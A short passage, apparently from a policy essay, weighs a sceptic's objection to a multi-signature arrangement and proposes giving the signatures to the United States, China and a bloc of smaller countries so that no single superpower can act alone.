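The sceptic's best answer is that the holders would not be independent. The same few governments would appoint, fund and threaten all three, so whoever corrupted one might well corrupt the rest. Drafters could instead give the signatures to institutions that answer to rival powers, for example one each to the United States, China and a group of smaller countries. Because two signatures would be needed, neither superpower could act alone, but together they could overrule everyone else. Smaller countries already risk being overruled by a private deal between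 Washington and Beijing, and this arrangement would at least give them one of the signatures.
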